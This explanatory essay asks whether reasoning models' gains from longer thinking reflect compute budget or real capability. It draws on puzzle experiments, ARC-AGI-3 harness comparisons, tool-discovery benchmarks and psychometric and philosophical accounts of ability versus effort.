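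Two attempts per question is a poor baseline, though, because a vote between two different answers is a tie. A single attempt did just as well, at 51.8%. A limit of three attempts gives a fairer measure of the gain, with the classifier reaching 57.5% and random allocation 53.4%. The classifier may also do less well on new questions. In a separate test with ten random splits of the data, it matched the ideal choice 82% of the time, compared with over 91% in the main results.

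Another approach trains the language model itself. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), the model works on several problems within one token limit during reinforcement learning. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) explains why this can work better than penalizing every token. Extra thinking does no harm unless it leaves too few tokens for another answer. Thinking that raises the chance of solving one problem from 60% to 80% is worthwhile if the other answers still fit, but not if it uses up the tokens needed for a problem the model would have solved half the time.

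The limit has to suit the problems. In the April experiments, the tightest limit led to the fewest tokens but also the lowest accuracy, 86.6% on MATH-500 and 61.1% on a set of olympiad problems. The later paper's analysis also assumes that the model finishes the problems in order. This kind of training may therefore teach a model to be concise but not to skip a hard question and take an easier one first, which the DeepSeek models failed to do in Fan and colleagues' exams.

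### Allocation and ability

Bad allocation can lower a model's score without reducing what it can solve. In the two-question example, dividing 6,000 tokens well gives an expected score of 155 points and dividing them badly gives 123, although the model's chance of solving each question with a given number of tokens is the same in both cases. Dividing compute better can also raise the performance curve for a whole set of tasks, even if the model gets no better at any individual problem.

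We therefore can't tell from an exam score under a shared budget which questions a model would solve if given each one separately. Fan and colleagues are right to treat budget allocation as a separate capability.

It isn't clear that current models are incapable of judging how much thinking a problem needs. Reinforcement learning usually rewards them for one problem at a time, so they get little training in choosing which of several problems to skip. They didn't respond to a planning prompt, which suggests that instructions alone aren't enough, but a model trained on exams with varied point values and a visible token count might do much better.

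For now, the evidence on who should divide up the compute favours the budget reading. Equal shares beat the models' own choices on long exams, and a small classifier that can't solve mathematics problems came close to the ideal allocation. But the classifier learned from thousands of earlier attempts at similar questions, and the retry rule needs a reliable check on the answer. When neither earlier attempts nor a reliable check is available, the model has to rely on its own judgement to decide whether to keep going.

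## Does more thinking reach harder and unfamiliar problems?

A problem can be hard because the solution takes many steps or because it needs a method the model doesn't have. A larger compute budget allows more steps, but it helps with a missing method only if the model can find it by thinking longer. Puzzles of adjustable size help separate these difficulties, because a bigger puzzle needs more steps but the same method.

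### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known experiment of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
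- In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers change places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking versions did better. On large ones, accuracy fell to almost zero for all the models. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

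The versions with thinking kept their lead on medium-sized puzzles when both versions had the same total number of tokens and could use them on repeated attempts. On MATH-500, the versions without thinking nearly matched them under the same conditions. This fits the earlier suggestion that more reliable steps matter most on long tasks, but it isn't a clean test because the versions without thinking also had further training after pretraining.

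Most surprisingly, the models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but began to write shorter ones near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most models were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues inferred a fundamental limit on how far thinking can scale with difficulty.

### Which findings survive the replies

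*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that Apple's experiment had confused reasoning with writing out long answers. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. The Apple researchers later dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

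The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 or 50 of 255, so stopping early can't be the whole explanation.

The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original experiment counted these impossible cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings.

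Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate of their success rate. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. The Apple researchers reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't test reasoning. That is a fair objection to treating the program as a discovery, but it implies that the models know the method, so their failures at Tower of Hanoi are poor evidence that they lack it.

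Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem. It also used fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, even though each request needed only a short answer.

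When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, and they kept using many tokens. A model therefore does not always produce shorter traces when a puzzle is too hard.

On River Crossing puzzles that can be solved, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four but did worst on four or five pairs with a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier because one pair can ferry the others across a pair at a time, returning alone for the next. This keeps every actor with their own agent and takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. A boat for three doesn't allow this routine, so the solver has to search for a safe sequence. Gemini also had little trouble with boats for two, which can take at most three pairs across, so the early failures on small puzzles were specific to certain models.

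These replies don't refute the collapse on Tower of Hanoi or the drop in trace length for the models of early 2025, though nobody has established what caused the drop. Neither finding establishes a fundamental limit.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing t moves without an error is p^t. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks. With 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a flawless run is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%.

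| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost zero | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would succeed 77% of the time with eight disks, 60% with nine and 36% with ten. Accuracy on the whole puzzle can therefore fall steeply even if the model uses the right method throughout and gets no worse at individual moves.

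If the models failed at Tower of Hanoi because they lacked a method, giving them one should help. But when Shojaee and colleagues put a complete algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They took this as a sign of a deeper weakness in reasoning, but it is better evidence that the models couldn't reliably carry out a long series of known steps.

The researchers reported the same result for Checker Jumping, but the algorithm they supplied there was a search that tries legal moves and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't specify which move is right, and carrying it out could take many more steps than the solution itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the models could follow a known solution.

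*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of failed execution by Qwen3-4B, a small model, with thinking off. The model got the first 22 moves of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle right, then made an illegal move at the 23rd. It continued with invalid moves and at move 63 reported that every disk had reached the target peg, although 63 moves is the solution length for six disks and seven disks need 127.

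A constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk puzzles almost every time. If "almost every time" means 95%, a constant error rate would give it a 66% chance of solving an eight-disk puzzle, but its accuracy on those was close to zero. It must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

The Apple researchers also argue that random sampling of tokens doesn't explain the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed when it always chose the most probable token. That rules out one source of errors, but a model can make mistakes in execution without randomness. R1 did better with sampling, solving 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, compared with almost none without it.

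The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles. Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, as Lawsen notes, while a short River Crossing puzzle can require search. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) links what a model can learn on these puzzles to both the number of possible actions and the growth in solution length.

### Following a plan for thousands of steps

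In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured execution separately from planning and knowledge by giving models the plan and the facts they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. The model then received words one at a time, looked up each word's number and kept a running total.

With thinking off, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Within 15 steps, though, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. Larger models completed more steps before making an error, although none of them needed extra knowledge or a better plan.

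The models also made more errors per step as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with sets containing a chosen share of errors. The more of the earlier answers were wrong, the lower the accuracy at the 100th step, even for very large models. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most probable continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors. This would help explain why estimates that assume a constant error rate predict too few failures on long tasks.

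Turning thinking on stopped earlier errors from lowering the Qwen3 models' accuracy, which stayed stable at the 100th step even when every earlier answer was wrong. The thinking traces didn't refer back to those answers, and removing the earlier history also helped models without thinking. Some of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring earlier answers rather than from the additional computation.

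The researchers then asked models to add up a long list of words in one response, and measured the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

The p^t formula can turn these lengths into error rates. The number of steps that a model completes with probability s is

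H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For GPT-5, s = 0.8 and H = 2,176 imply about one error in 9,750 steps, compared with about one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ten-question test would hardly distinguish the two models because both would nearly always get a perfect score. Small gains on short tests can therefore correspond to large gains on long tasks.

On the running-total task, extra attempts were a poor substitute for a longer trace because a single attempt has to get many steps right. Voting only slightly increased the problem length that models could manage. On GSM8K, by contrast, Ghosal and colleagues got better results from many short traces than from one long one, because each attempt at a short word problem has a good chance of success.

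The test is an imperfect measure of long reasoning. A model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, so a long list doesn't strictly require a long chain of dependent steps. The researchers also counted any error as a failure, but in many real tasks a model can notice and undo a mistake.

### When the method is missing

To test directly whether a model can find a method, researchers could remove the method from the model and ask the model to invent it again. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) does roughly this. It trains models to unlearn well-known algorithms, then gives them problems that call for those algorithms.

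One of the algorithms was Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes, which repeatedly picks the unvisited point with the smallest known distance from the start. In one run, a small Qwen3 reasoning model identified its first method as too slow. Its reasoning then included Dijkstra's rule for picking the next point, followed by the objection that this was Prim's algorithm, a similar method for a different problem.

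Without feedback from a verifier, the models' responses became shorter over successive rounds and contained fewer ideas. Some models stopped trying to solve the problem or blamed the testing environment. This resembles the shortening in the Apple experiment, but the causes may differ. These models may have run out of ideas, whereas the Apple task required writing out a thousand known moves.

### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI

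ARC Prize's tests try to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 took the test at two compute settings. It scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, a gain of roughly five points for each tenfold increase. The extra compute helped, but o3 already solved most of the tasks at the lower setting.

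ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a system solved half the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%.

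ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's newest model in September 2026 with two harnesses, the programs that pass information between the game and the model.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
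| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The difference is what the model can use from earlier in the game. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter also condenses the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

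OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness at the time discarded private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained private reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. The company had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests also found a token saving. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

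*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. With effort set to "none", Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve, so better handling of the game's history probably explains much of that lead.

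The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, with 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Even Astra's lowest score with that harness, 17.5%, was more than twice Sol's, so the harness accounts for only part of the progress.

In the Standard harness, raising effort from low to max added 45 points, most of them by "high", but the total cost fell by almost a third. This doesn't fit a simple budget reading, in which a higher score requires more compute. Thinking more before each action probably saved Astra from many useless actions later. In the Provider Adapter, all the scores are too close to 100% to show how much effort matters.

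ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every company's models face the same conditions. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra did not do. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. This setup is arguably closer to the human test, since people remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

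Astra's low number of actions is the best evidence that it wasn't simply trying everything. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on rules, positions and plans in a compact notation of its own. Astra may still have searched at length in its private reasoning, imagining moves without making them. But such a search needs a good model of the game, which Astra had to build from a few observations.

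A third harness let Astra write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols, and a check that compared its predictions with what happened. Those programs did much of the searching, but Astra first had to work out what to search for.

ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. Twenty-five demonstration games were also public before Astra's release, so the format may have been familiar even if the tested games weren't.

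*GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's set of math problems with known answers. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, although Epoch has since corrected many of the problems. Astra resolved only two of 68 open conjectures in the benchmark run of FrontierMath Erdős, so its nearly perfect score on problems with known answers didn't carry over to unsolved ones.

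### A shortcut that models rarely take

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice an efficient method when nobody points it out. An agent has to complete five computer-administration tasks using 28 tools with random names such as "fn_3d8a", and it learns what each tool does by trying it. In one version, seven of the tools exchange names between tasks.

Suppose tool A reads files, B lists users and C tests a network connection. After the change, A tests the connection, B reads files and C lists users. An agent that wants to read a file calls A and finds the connection test. It knows the connection test used to be at C, so C must now hold something else. It calls C and finds the user list, which used to be at B. It then calls B and finds the file reader.

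The rule, which Toh and colleagues call cycle tracing, is to call the old name of whichever tool has just responded. If the agent knew all the old names, this always finds the missing tool in a seven-name cycle within six extra calls. Trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average. The agent doesn't need to know how many names have moved, or that they form a cycle.

Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next name in the chain within three actions on 11.0% of opportunities, about the 10.8% expected from random choice among the names it had already identified. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 12% to 14%, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Its results at low and high effort were slightly better than chance, but higher effort did not consistently improve them.

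More effort still helped the models finish. When names changed between tasks, Gemini completed all five tasks in 10% of episodes at low effort and 90% at high effort, and Sonnet went from 60% to 100%. In failed low-effort episodes, Gemini always gave up early, while Sonnet used up its 100 actions on a task.

Thinking longer made the models' search less wasteful but didn't lead them to the shortcut. Gemini used about 3,300 to 3,400 tokens per solved task at every effort level. Sonnet used 13,274 at low effort and 11,652 at high effort, where it also made fewer calls to tools it had already explored. These results don't support the paper's abstract, which describes the extra effort as brute-force search that uses more compute.

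The models' maps were also incomplete. By the end of the first task, Gemini had successfully used about 21 of the 28 tools and Sonnet about 22, so the chain could sometimes lead to a tool they hadn't identified. This makes the comparison with the ideal number of calls somewhat unfair, but it doesn't explain why the models so rarely took the next step when their own records showed what it was.

Better memory didn't solve the problem either. With a stored table of tool names, Gemini repeated fewer calls, but it followed the chain on only 12.8% of opportunities, which wasn't reliably better than chance. Toh and colleagues didn't report telling the models about cycle tracing. Doing so would show whether the models can carry out the method but don't come up with it on their own.

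### Search, method or both

The results show models using extra compute to search, and also using methods that work on unfamiliar problems. In ScrambleToolBench, higher effort mostly made the search more persistent and better organised. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra worked out the rules of new games with fewer actions than most people needed, which is hard to explain by trial and error alone. Different models took these two tests, so the difference may come from the newer model as much as from the type of problem.

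Counting trials as well as tokens would help distinguish trial-and-error search from a better method. A model that thinks longer and needs fewer trials is getting more out of each observation, either by reasoning about it or by searching internally. If it succeeds more often only because it makes more trials, the extra compute is going into search. In ScrambleToolBench, Sonnet made fewer repeated calls at higher effort, so by this measure its improvement wasn't pure brute force, even though it never adopted the best method.

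A model also has to carry out a general method reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the plan for adding up the words, but GPT-5 could follow it for 18 times as many steps. Neither model had to discover anything in that test, so the gap came from how reliably each carried out the plan, and possibly from how long each thought.

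## What separates ability from effort in psychology and philosophy?

GPT-5's much longer run of correct additions could come from greater ability, longer thinking, or both. Designers of tests for people face the same problem, because a score depends on both what someone can do and how long they take.

### Speed and ability in mental tests

*Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) describes two ideal kinds of test that Gulliksen defined in 1950. A pure speed test has unlimited questions that every test taker can answer, so only pace counts. A pure power test has a fixed set of questions of varying difficulty and no time limit, so only the number of correct answers counts. Van der Linden finds it odd to ignore time even on a power test, because it isn't obvious why two people who get the same number right should count as performing equally when one takes far less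 time.

In 1937, Thurstone defined a person's ability as the level of difficulty at which they would have an even chance of success if they had infinite time. This definition works badly for a language model that can try again whenever a checker rejects its answer. With infinite attempts, any model with the slightest chance of success would solve the problem, so every such model would have unlimited ability.

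Later psychologists built time into the formula for a right answer. In Roskam's model of 1987, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + ln t − b))),

where θ is the person's mental speed on a logarithmic scale, t is the time spent and b is the difficulty of the question. Someone with half the mental speed who takes twice as long does equally well, and with enough time anyone can solve anything.

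Wang and Hanson proposed a different formula in 2005. In simplified form, without its allowances for guessing and for differences between questions, it replaces θ + ln t with θ − k/t, where θ is now ability and k measures how slow the person is and how time-consuming the question is. The penalty for too little time, k/t, shrinks as t grows, so the chance of success levels off at a value set by θ and b. The table gives an invented example of each formula, with θ − b = −2 in Roskam's, and θ = b and k = 2 in Wang and Hanson's.

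| Time spent | Roskam | Wang and Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 35% | 38% |
| 16 | 68% | 47% |
| 64 | 90% | 49% |

Roskam's formula is close to the budget reading, while Wang and Hanson's is close to the capability reading. A tester who stopped at four units of time could hardly tell the two formulas apart.

Under Roskam's formula, the time needed for a given chance of success grows exponentially with difficulty. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several cognitive domains, models' average token use per question also rose roughly exponentially with difficulty. This is weak support for the formula, because it doesn't show how much the extra tokens helped.

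Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, kept speed and ability apart. The framework, which appeared as a journal article in 2007, gives each person an ability θ and a speed τ, and each question a difficulty b and a time intensity β. In simplified form,

chance of a right answer = Φ(θ − b),

average logarithm of the time taken = β − τ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A person whose τ is higher by 0.69 typically takes half as long on every question. The separate β matters because a question can be slow without being hard, such as a long but simple sum.

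Although θ is a separate term in the formula, it depends on how fast the person works. Van der Linden assumes that each person works at a constant speed during the test, and that this choice of speed also fixes their accuracy, so someone who slowed down would have a different θ. A reasoning model at low effort and the same model at maximum effort would therefore count as two test takers, each with its own speed and ability. The performance curve shows how their scores are related.

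The framework also explains why correlations between time and accuracy can mislead. Each person may be less accurate when hurrying, yet speed and accuracy can rise together across a population if the most able people are also the fastest. In an adaptive test that van der Linden helped to study, ability and speed were unrelated, but more able people spent longer on the test because the software gave them harder questions, which tended to take more time. Similarly, a link between long traces and wrong answers across many problems doesn't show how a longer trace would affect one model's answer to one problem.

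### Quality of evidence and caution

People choose, often without noticing, how much accuracy to give up for speed. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* therefore warns against using accuracy or speed alone to measure ability.

The drift-diffusion model explains this trade-off for quick choices between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Noisy evidence adds up until the total reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then gives the corresponding answer. With a standard amount of noise and a starting point halfway between the boundaries,

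accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−av)),

average decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(av / 2).

Here v is the quality of the evidence gathered per unit of time, and a is the distance between the boundaries, which represents caution.

A person with v = 1 and a = 2 is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Someone with v = 0.5 and a = 4 is also right 88% of the time, but takes 3.05 units on average, four times as long. With v = 0, accuracy is 50% however cautious the person is, even at a = 20, where they would take 100 units on average.

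In this model, accuracy depends only on the product of ability (v) and effort (a), so there is no fact about what share of it comes from each. Ability and effort are still separate quantities, and an observer who knows both accuracy and decision times can work out their values.

*Cognitive psychology meets psychometric theory* (2011) examines how the drift-diffusion model relates to ordinary models of test scores. It concludes that, if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes, the ordinary models suit attitudes but not abilities. Those models subtract a question's difficulty from the person's ability, so the result is negative for a hard question. A negative value of v would mean that evidence builds up for the wrong answer and that more caution makes that answer more likely. This makes sense for an attitude, where a negative value means being against something. But someone with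 no ability should be guessing, so the paper gives ability a natural zero point.

For language models, the drift-diffusion formula describes one use of compute exactly. Suppose a model keeps attempting a two-option question until one answer is k votes ahead. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−k · ln(p / (1 − p)))).

The required lead k corresponds to caution, and the logarithm of the odds corresponds to v. With p = 0.6 and a lead of 5, the vote is right 88% of the time and takes about 19 attempts on average. With p = 0.55 and a lead of 10, it is equally accurate but takes about 76 attempts. The logarithm of the odds can also be negative. With p = 0.4 and a lead of 5, the vote is right only 12% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would make it less accurate.

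The analogy fits a single reasoning trace much less well. In the drift-diffusion model, time brings in new evidence. A language model working on a fixed question without tools has all its evidence from the start and has to work out what follows. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, separated collecting evidence from drawing conclusions by giving people and models a task that required first one and then the other. Extended reasoning greatly improved how well models drew conclusions. In the drift-diffusion model, that improvement would have to be a change in v, not in caution.

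The drift rate v also stays constant during a decision, whereas an AI model may progress quickly after finding the right method halfway through a trace, or make no progress after an early mistake. If v is above zero, enough caution brings accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, but forcing AI models to continue their traces on GSM8K eventually lowered their accuracy.

### Do the same problems take people and models longer?

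*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) compared people's response times with reasoning models' token counts on the same problems. The problems came from seven types of task, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC. The researchers counted tokens instead of measuring the models' processing time because processing time depends largely on the hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

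Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both among problems of the same type and between types. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the ARC puzzles took the most of both.

The match between types of task is the less surprising result, since almost any measure of work would rank a grid puzzle above a sum. Even within one type, people and models may both take longer on a problem simply because it has more text. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, a study of finding the best explanation for a set of facts, the correlation between an item's length and human response time was 0.67. The researchers therefore removed the effect of length from human response times and gpt-oss-120b's token counts, and the link between the two remained highly significant.

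In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a correlation doesn't show that people and models reason in similar ways. They changed the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, although people took longer over the double-digit sums.

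The arithmetic result shows a clear mismatch between people and the model. The accuracy result is harder to interpret, because removing the trace won't lower accuracy if the model can solve the problem in a single pass, even if it normally writes more about harder problems. Similarly, a person who checks every sum twice takes longer than necessary, especially on long sums. But the experiment does show that most of the tokens weren't needed for a right answer, so the token count on those tasks doesn't measure how many tokens the problem requires.

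Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned from training data in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and now reproduce that pattern. This could well be right for models trained to imitate traces, but it would be harder to apply to a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write longer traces through reinforcement learning. De Varda and colleagues reply to their critics that the match is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining, and that a trace doesn't have to be faithful to account for the effort of human thinking.

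*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two gpt-oss models at several effort settings and found that the setting made no difference to how well token counts matched human response times. This reveals little about how much the models were thinking, because if higher effort doubled the token count for every problem, the correlation between the logarithms of tokens and time would stay the same.

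The match doesn't extend to every task either. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the words that took people longer also took more tokens, but the overall results did not support a general correspondence between models and people.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. People spent less time when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while models spent more tokens. Comparisons across different problems hide this difference because both people and models take longer on harder ones. Holding the problem constant also removes the ambiguity in the medical tests described earlier.

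A person who gives up early on a problem might have solved it with more persistence. Similarly, a model that fails after one long attempt might have succeeded if the same number of tokens had been divided among several fresh attempts. Response times and token counts alone therefore can't show whether a failure is due to ability or effort.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. Limited memory, distraction and slips affect performance. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away" follows the rules of English, but most people can't understand it when they first hear it. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse ran away.

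The pencil doesn't teach them any grammar. If a reasoning trace works like the pencil, extra compute lets a model show a competence it already had. The budget reading is then about performance and the capability reading is about competence, so both can be true of the same model.

Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a difference in results shows a difference in competence only if both sides worked under comparable constraints. A person who glimpses a picture for a tenth of a second and a program that has every pixel don't face comparable constraints. The same applies to a model that has to answer at once and a student with scrap paper.

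The danger is that a model's defender can blame every failure on performance. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is right that one failed item doesn't prove a failure of capability, because ambiguous wording, an unstable output or a fault in reading the answer could also have caused it. But anyone who offers such an explanation should name the obstacle, so that someone can remove it and test the model again. For Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen named the length of the answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed when it had to give only a few moves at a time.

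If competence is to explain a reasoning model's performance, the same knowledge should account for many different successes, and the failures should disappear predictably when the limits are lifted. The program that moves 15 disks is some evidence of this for Tower of Hanoi. A single success in a billion attempts would not be evidence of it, because luck is a more likely explanation than knowledge limited by a small budget.

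### What a model would do if it tried

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin start from how philosophers analyse human abilities. They propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". So a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one.

The account gives a definite answer only if it includes a limit on time or compute. Someone may be able to run 10 kilometres if she tries, but not in 20 minutes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes such a limit by sorting tasks according to the model's probability of success within a given compute budget. A task is effectively impossible if that probability is close to zero, and within the model's capability only if it exceeds a chosen threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

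If the threshold for capability is an 80% chance of success, a model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts lacks the capability when given one attempt. With 100 attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of success is 87%, so the model and checker together have it. People who disagree about whether the model can solve the problem may simply have different budgets in mind. The account still allows two models to differ at every feasible budget. It treats budget and capability as competing explanations only when someone claims an ability without specifying a budget.

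What counts as trying is harder to settle. A model at a low effort setting still works on the task, but more briefly. Whether its output is directed at the task is a better sign of trying than the effort setting, because it separates a refusal from a short attempt.

Further training is a harder case. Developers sometimes train a model briefly on a task to find out what it can do, because a prompt alone may not bring out its best performance. But the training may also teach it something new. A student who would pass a French exam after a year's course can't speak French now. If a handful of examples improves a model's performance a lot, the model probably already had the ability. That conclusion doesn't follow when the improvement comes after thousands of attempts in a long run of reinforcement learning.

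### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. Whatever a judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line, so it passes any conversation test of up to an hour. Block held that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it as well as on the behaviour itself.

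If Block is right, no performance curve can prove that a model reasons. His machine would get a perfect score with very little compute, since each reply takes only a search through a list. It would therefore meet the weakest version of the capability reading, that a model solves more problems than others at equal compute. At the opposite extreme, a program that tries every possible proof until a checker accepts one uses almost unlimited compute and has no skill in choosing. Most people would hesitate to call either a good reasoner, so on Block's view the dispute between the budget and capability readings leaves out the main question, which is how the system gets its answers.

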